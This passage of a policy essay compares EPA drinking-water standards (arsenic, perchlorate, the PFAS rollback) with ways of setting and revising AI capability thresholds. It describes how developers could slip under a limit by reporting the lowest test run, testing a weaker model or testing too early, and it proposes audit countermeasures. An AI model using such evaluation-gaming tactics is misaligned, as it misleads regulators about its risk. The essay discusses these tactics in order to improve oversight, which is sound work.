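| Adding clean samples after a bad one | Adding tasks that the model is sure to fail | An investigation after a bad result |
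| Choosing low-risk homes or flushing taps | Testing a weaker version of the model | Mandatory sampling at the highest-risk homes |
| Sampling when contamination is low | Testing too early in training, or after staff already use the model | Mandatory sampling in the worst month |
| Not reporting | Withholding incidents | A penalty for the missing report itself |

A developer can get a model under a limit by choosing which test run to report. Suppose a model solves half of all dangerous tasks of a certain kind, and the developer tests it five times on 20 of them. The lowest of the five scores will typically be about 37 percent, so the developer could report a score below a limit of 40 percent. A plan filed before testing would prevent this if the developer had to report every run. An auditor could check the compute logs for omitted runs, much as federal auditors check state files for unreported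 violations.

To prevent a weaker version from being tested, the auditor could record the tested model's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. The regulator could then compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. The fingerprint would not show whether the testers had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, so the plan would also have to specify the tools and time for testing. Like the ban on flushing taps, this requirement would guard against falsely reassuring results, which testers can get even with the right model.

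The water rule on when to test needs more adaptation for AI. EPA requires utilities to test for chlorine by-products in the month when levels have historically been highest, usually in warm weather. An AI model's risk tends to rise as training continues and as the model gets more access to tools. A regulator could therefore require tests at set points during training and again before staff use the model internally, since a test just before public release would have come too late for Hugging Face.

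Screening reported results for suspicious patterns, one of the remedies for drinking water, would hardly work for AI. Andarge and colleagues could detect suspicious lead results because about 50,000 water systems report to EPA, so a cluster at the threshold stands out. With only a handful of frontier developers, a result just below a limit could easily be a coincidence, and an AI regulator would have to inspect the company's records to find out whether it was.

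## Revising thresholds as the science changes

Sampling rules and penalties can make a utility or an AI company comply with a limit, but they can't correct a limit that is out of date. Congress expected knowledge about drinking water to change, so it gave EPA a timetable for finding new contaminants and reviewing old standards, but few standards have changed as a result.

### Finding new contaminants

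Every five years, EPA publishes a candidate list of unregulated contaminants that are known or expected to occur in public water systems. For the 2009 list, it considered about 7,500 contaminants and kept 116, according to the Congressional Research Service. The draft of the sixth list, published in April 2026, includes PFAS. Under the U.S. Code, nobody can challenge EPA's choice of candidates in court.

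EPA also has to find out how common the candidates are. Every five years it names up to 30 unregulated contaminants, and all water systems with more than 10,000 users and a representative sample of smaller systems must test for them. EPA pays for the smaller systems' tests. If the governors of at least seven states nominate a contaminant, EPA has to include it. But EPA cannot order monitoring for a contaminant until a validated test exists and enough laboratories can run it.

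At the minimum pace of five decisions every five years, EPA would need more than a century to decide on all 109 candidates on its 2016 list. The usual obstacle is missing data. In the round of decisions that ended in 2021, 84 of the contaminants under consideration lacked a peer-reviewed risk assessment or nationally representative data on how often they occur.

In four rounds, EPA decided not to regulate 30 contaminants and to regulate two, PFOA and PFOS. Outside those rounds, it decided to regulate perchlorate in 2011 and four more PFAS (three chemicals and a mixture) in 2024. That makes seven decisions to regulate since 1996, and only the six on PFAS have led to final standards. EPA regulated another 11 contaminants in that period under other parts of the Act, mostly microbes, disinfectants and their by-products.

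Regulating only a few candidates is not necessarily a failure. EPA rejected many because utilities seldom detected them or because the health risk was low, and the 1986 quota had already shown the drawbacks of regulating contaminants just to reach a number. But a contaminant that stays on the list for lack of data may be dangerous, and the Act sets no deadline for collecting those data.

### Reviewing existing standards

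EPA must review every standard at least once every six years and revise it "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's figures show how rarely a review has led to a new rule:

| Review completed | Standards reviewed | Chosen for revision | Revised by September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 69 | 1 | 1 |
| 2010 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 2017 | 76 | 8 | 0 |
| 2024 | All except PFAS | 0 | 0 |

The six-year reviews have led to only one completed revision. EPA chose the coliform rule for revision in 2003 and finished in 2013. The four standards it chose in 2010 include the caps on acrylamide and epichlorohydrin. EPA has made other important revisions, such as those for arsenic and lead, but the reviews did not prompt them.

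Utilities usually have three years to comply. EPA can give all of them up to two more if they need time to build, and a state can do the same for a single system. These periods make sense for a town that has to design, finance and construct a treatment plant.

Congress also required each revision to "maintain, or provide for greater, protection of the health of persons", a provision known as the anti-backsliding rule. The D.C. Circuit has read this to mean that revised regulations "may increase but not decrease health protections". Because the rule protects people's health and does not mention the number itself, EPA could presumably raise a limit if new evidence showed that the higher concentration was just as safe.

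### Arsenic: an interim limit that lasted three decades

In 1975 the old arsenic limit of 50 micrograms per litre became an interim standard under the new Safe Drinking Water Act. EPA was supposed to revise the interim standards, but in 1986 Congress declared the existing ones to be regular standards. EPA lowered the arsenic limit to 10 only after Congress set a deadline for a new rule, and utilities did not have to meet the new limit until 2006.

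EPA has since completed four reviews without choosing arsenic for revision. In January 2025, about six months after the fourth review, it published a new arsenic risk assessment with a higher estimate of cancer risk at a given dose than the previous one. The next review is not due until 2030. EPA may act sooner, but if it waited for that review, took three and a half years to propose and finish a rule, and gave utilities three years to comply, a tighter limit would apply from about 2037.

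If the risk estimate rose, EPA would have to weigh costs and benefits again before lowering the limit. In its 2001 analysis, the benefits of a limit of 5 would have covered the cost if they had been a third higher than EPA's highest estimate, so the case for keeping 10 could change without a dramatic discovery.

### Perchlorate: a decision EPA could not take back

Perchlorate is a chemical in rocket fuel and explosives that can interfere with the thyroid gland. In 2008 EPA made a preliminary decision not to regulate it. In 2011 EPA decided that perchlorate did need a limit. That decision gave the agency until February 2013 to propose one, but it didn't publish a proposal until June 2019, more than six years late. A year later it withdrew the 2011 decision and announced that it would not regulate perchlorate.

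In 2023 the D.C. Circuit overturned the withdrawal, so EPA again had a duty to set a limit. Thompson Hine's *EPA Proposes to Partially Rescind PFAS Drinking Water Standards* describes the ruling as preventing EPA from using new science as grounds to withdraw a decision to regulate. EPA has since proposed a limit again, but 15 years after the original decision it has still not set a final federal standard.

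The ruling makes the Act stricter than the anti-backsliding rule alone would, because it commits EPA as soon as the agency decides to regulate, before it has chosen a number. This protects the public if EPA changes its mind under pressure. It also gives EPA a reason to delay the decision until it is very sure, and EPA already has trouble getting enough data. Although the court could stop EPA from reversing its decision, the agency still did not write a limit on time.

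### PFAS: a limit under attack before anyone has to meet it

EPA took PFOA and PFOS through every step, listing them as candidates in 2009, deciding to regulate them in 2021, and publishing limits in April 2024. Utilities must meet those limits by April 2029, almost 20 years after the listing. EPA moved much faster on the other four PFAS standards, publishing its preliminary decision and the proposed standards together in March 2023 and finalizing both 13 months later.

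EPA later used that shortcut as the basis for a rollback. In May 2025 it said it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but delay them until 2031, and rescind the other four standards: the limits for PFHxS, PFNA and HFPO-DA, and the Hazard Index for mixtures. Utilities and industry groups had already challenged the 2024 rule in the D.C. Circuit, and in September 2025 EPA asked the court to strike down the four standards without fully considering the case.

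The court refused in January 2026 because the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action", according to the Environmental and Energy Law Program. EPA then asked the court to separate the dispute over the four standards and put it on hold while the agency prepared to repeal them. The court refused that request in March and heard arguments on 18 September.

In the meantime, EPA itself had proposed to repeal the standards. EPA's *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026) relies on a procedural argument. The Act allows EPA to publish a proposed limit "concurrent with the determination to regulate". In 2023 EPA read "determination" to include a preliminary one. It now argues that the word means only the final determination, so the public should have had two rounds of comments, one on whether to regulate and another on the standards.

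The new reading fits the wording, because the same sentence uses "determination to regulate" for the final decision a few words earlier. What the public lost is less clear, since people could object to both the decision and the standards in the single comment round. The Environmental and Energy Law Program warns that the proposal could slow future drinking-water rules. If EPA does rescind the four standards, the selection process that Congress created in 1996 will have produced federal limits for only two contaminants.

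EPA must also overcome the anti-backsliding rule, which Pillsbury notes opponents may invoke. According to Thompson Hine, EPA argues that the rule applies only to revisions of lawfully made standards. EPA similarly argues that the perchlorate ruling doesn't apply, because this time it is correcting a procedural mistake and has not reassessed the science.

If the courts accept this argument, a new administration could avoid the anti-backsliding rule by finding a procedural flaw in its predecessor's work, and long rulemakings offer many places to look for one. If the courts reject it, EPA might have to keep a standard that it believes it had no power to issue. It would be safest for a court to decide whether the original procedure was unlawful before the agency relies on that claim. The D.C. Circuit could do so in the case before it.

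EPA's *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels* (2026) proposes exempting water systems from the PFOA and PFOS limits until April 2031 if they request it. According to Morgan Lewis' *EPA Proposes Two New Rulemakings Set to Shape Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026), systems with results above 12 nanograms per litre, three times the limit, would have to take short-term measures to reduce exposure. Earthjustice, NRDC and the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) call the plan an "unprecedented nationwide exemption-by-rule".

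The limit would remain at 4.0, but some customers would wait two more years to be protected by it. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) reports that water systems with at least one average above the limit serve about 54.7 million people, although not all of them necessarily drink water at that level. A rule against weakening the limit gives limited protection if an agency can keep postponing the compliance date.

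EPA intended to finalise both proposals in 2026, according to Mondaq. Neither was final on 21 November, so the 2024 requirements still stood.

### Who can change an AI threshold

AI rules vary much more in how easily people can change them:

| Rule | Who can change it | Main steps | Limit on weakening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drinking-water standard | EPA | Proposal, public comments and final rule, then usually three to five years to comply | Must protect health at least as well |
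| EU compute threshold | European Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block | None |
| California compute threshold | State legislature | Yearly recommendation from the Department of Technology, then a new law | None |
| Company framework | The company | New version, which large developers must publish in California | None in SB 53 |

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold of 10²⁵ operations and add other indicators to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period to six months. Drafting the act and consulting experts also take time, but the process is far faster than the one for a drinking-water rule.

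California's Department of Technology must assess the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. It already has a reason to recommend a change, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold.

Companies can revise their thresholds fastest. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need a regulator's approval. A developer that expects to miss its own standard can therefore change the standard first, although publishing the reasons may embarrass it.

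### A tighter commitment and a looser one

Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its commitments. It tightened one by promising sabotage risk reports for more capable future models, because it would have to explain the risk even if nobody could show that a model had crossed the threshold for automated research.

Anthropic loosened a more important commitment in February 2026, when it allowed itself to cite the risks from competitors' systems in its case for going ahead. An anti-backsliding rule would probably have blocked this change, or at least forced Anthropic to show that the change did not reduce safety.

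The revision as a whole is harder to judge because the current policy pairs the weaker promise with checks such as board approval of some risk reports. A weaker promise with better oversight could in principle leave the public safer than a strict promise that a company quietly interprets loosely. A regulator comparing two arsenic limits would only need to check which number was lower.

### The White House accord

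The US government's most prominent recent attempt to establish common standards leaves revision largely to the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

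- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these groups.

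The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord mentions that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets it as formal approval of industry self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

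The accord's auditors could help check whether a company's controls work, but they would have no common limit to judge the company against. If the companies agreed on one at their regular meetings, they would be writing their own limit and could weaken it at a later meeting. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board could provide some independence if it had the power to set standards or veto changes.

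### How often to review an AI limit

A six-year review would be far too slow for AI. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the compute needed for a given ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. After one year, a model just below a fixed compute threshold would be as capable as one that originally needed three times the threshold. That multiple would grow to 47 after three and a half years, the time EPA is allowed for proposing and finishing a new standard, and to 729 after six years.

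Even a yearly review could miss important changes. Anthropic's assessment of whether it had met its threshold for automated research changed between August and November 2026. A regulator whose annual review ended in September would have had to act between reviews or wait ten months for the next one.

Alternatively, a regulator could review its thresholds when the evidence changes, such as whenever the best model's score on an agreed index rises by a set amount or a developer finds that it can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. Scheduled reviews would still be useful as a backstop, because the index might not reflect the ability that mattered. The regulator should also be able to act on the result itself. California's department cannot, so it can reach the right conclusion every year without the thresholds changing.

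Legislators could have the compute threshold fall automatically as training becomes more efficient. This would avoid a political fight over each change, but there would instead be a fight over how fast the threshold should fall. If one expert thought efficiency doubled each year and another thought it rose sixfold, their thresholds would differ by a factor of nine after two years.

Frequent changes can also cause problems. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, and a new limit could halt one after the company had spent most of the money. A regulator could exempt runs already under way, but companies might then rush to start them before the change. EPA's record suggests that a shorter deadline does not by itself produce faster decisions. An agency without enough expert staff would probably miss a six-month deadline as well.

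Compliance periods need to vary more for AI than for drinking water. A developer can switch on an existing misuse filter or start reporting incidents within days or weeks, but it may need years to secure its data centres against a capable state. A single grace period of three to five years would let developers release several generations of models without filters, while a period of a few weeks would be too short for any company to meet the security requirement.

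EPA's monitoring of unregulated contaminants may suit AI better than its review schedule does, although this is an inference. An AI regulator could require the largest developers to test for capabilities that have no threshold yet and report the results. That would partly address Pachocki's worry that developers may not be testing for the next important capabilities. Like EPA, the regulator could order these tests only for capabilities that someone had thought of and knew how to measure.

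### Whether to forbid weaker AI limits

An anti-backsliding rule is attractive for AI because a developer is most likely to want a threshold weakened when its new model is about to cross it, which is when the limit matters most. The rule would also reassure a cautious company that, once it had paid to meet a standard, its competitors could not lobby to weaken it.

The main difficulty is that early limits may be too strict. When EPA set the present arsenic limit, it had decades of data on people who had drunk contaminated water. AI regulators have to act on much weaker evidence, and some of it may exaggerate the danger. In the laboratory trial, novices showed no statistically significant benefit from using models that do well on written tests of biology. A permanent limit based on written tests could keep useful models from researchers for little gain in safety.

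Whether the rule could correct such a mistake depends on what it freezes. In the earlier worked example, AI was allowed to at most double an attacker's chance of success if there were 50 attempted attacks a year, but to multiply it by up to 20 if there were only 5. Suppose the regulator assumed 50 and intelligence agencies later found 5. A rule that froze the capability threshold would keep the multiple at 2, while one that froze the tolerated risk would allow 20. If there turned out to be 500 attempts, freezing the tolerated risk would leave the regulator no room to allow any increase.

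Freezing the tolerated risk is closer to the Safe Drinking Water Act, which protects health. It would also allow for a limit like Pachocki's, which is supposed to end once developers can monitor their models better. But regulators can't measure AI risk well enough to settle disputes about it. A company that wanted a looser threshold would commission a lower estimate, and the regulator would have to prove it wrong. To make this tactic harder, the law could place the burden of proof on whoever wanted to loosen the limit and require an assessment by experts the company had not chosen.

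A rule against weakening commitments would probably backfire if applied to companies' own frameworks. SB 53 already makes large developers comply with what they publish. If they could never weaken a commitment, they would make fewer of them and word them more vaguely, and the rule would bind the most ambitious companies most tightly. Requiring a delay before weaker terms take effect would discourage companies less. A company could tighten its framework immediately but would have to announce any weaker version, say, 90 days before relying on it. Regulators and outside experts would then have time to object before the company released a model under the new terms.

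Officials might also hesitate to set any limit they could not later relax. EPA has faced a version of this problem since the perchlorate ruling. For AI, the ban on weakening a limit could start only after a trial period, once the regulator had reviewed the limit against evidence from real use and confirmed it. Until then, the regulator could tighten or relax it.

### Interim limits for urgent threats

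EPA can issue interim rules before weighing costs against benefits, and this power comes closest to the speed that AI would require. EPA must first consult the health secretary, and it must reissue or revise the rule within five years.

An AI regulator with a similar power could have responded to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face while investigators were still working out what had happened. It might have required every developer to cut experimental agents off from the internet during dangerous tests, unless the developer could show that its containment worked. The evidence for that specific measure would have been incomplete, but a few months' isolation would have been a modest burden compared with the harm from a worse attack.

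Interim limits can also do serious harm if they are wrong. An order to stop training or withdraw a widely used model could interrupt medical research and damage businesses that depend on the model. Some users might switch to foreign models with weaker safeguards. Officials could call a threat urgent to avoid public comment or to punish a company they dislike. A law could reduce these dangers by requiring a written finding, giving the company a quick hearing before a judge, and allowing officials to halt development only for the most severe threats.

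The interim arsenic standard stayed in force for so long that it suggests an interim AI limit should expire automatically, perhaps after six months, unless the regulator publishes its evidence and renews it. The current Act does not provide for an interim rule to lapse if EPA misses the five-year deadline for replacing it. With automatic expiry, a limit that was too strict would end without anyone having to win a political fight, and the regulator would have to explain why a limit was still needed while the evidence was fresh.

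If limits expire automatically, a company could wait for them to run out. Renewals would help, but repeated renewals could make a temporary limit permanent without it ever going through the full procedure. Legislators could allow one or two renewals and require an ordinary rule after that.

For threats that are worrying but not urgent, EPA can publish a health advisory, a non-binding estimate of how much of a contaminant is safe to drink for a day, ten days or a lifetime. It has issued advisories for more than 200 contaminants and later regulated many of them. Some states have used the figures in their own rules. An AI regulator could likewise publish a provisional capability threshold and explain how it might be wrong. Companies could ignore it, but researchers could test models against it before anyone had to decide whether to make it law.
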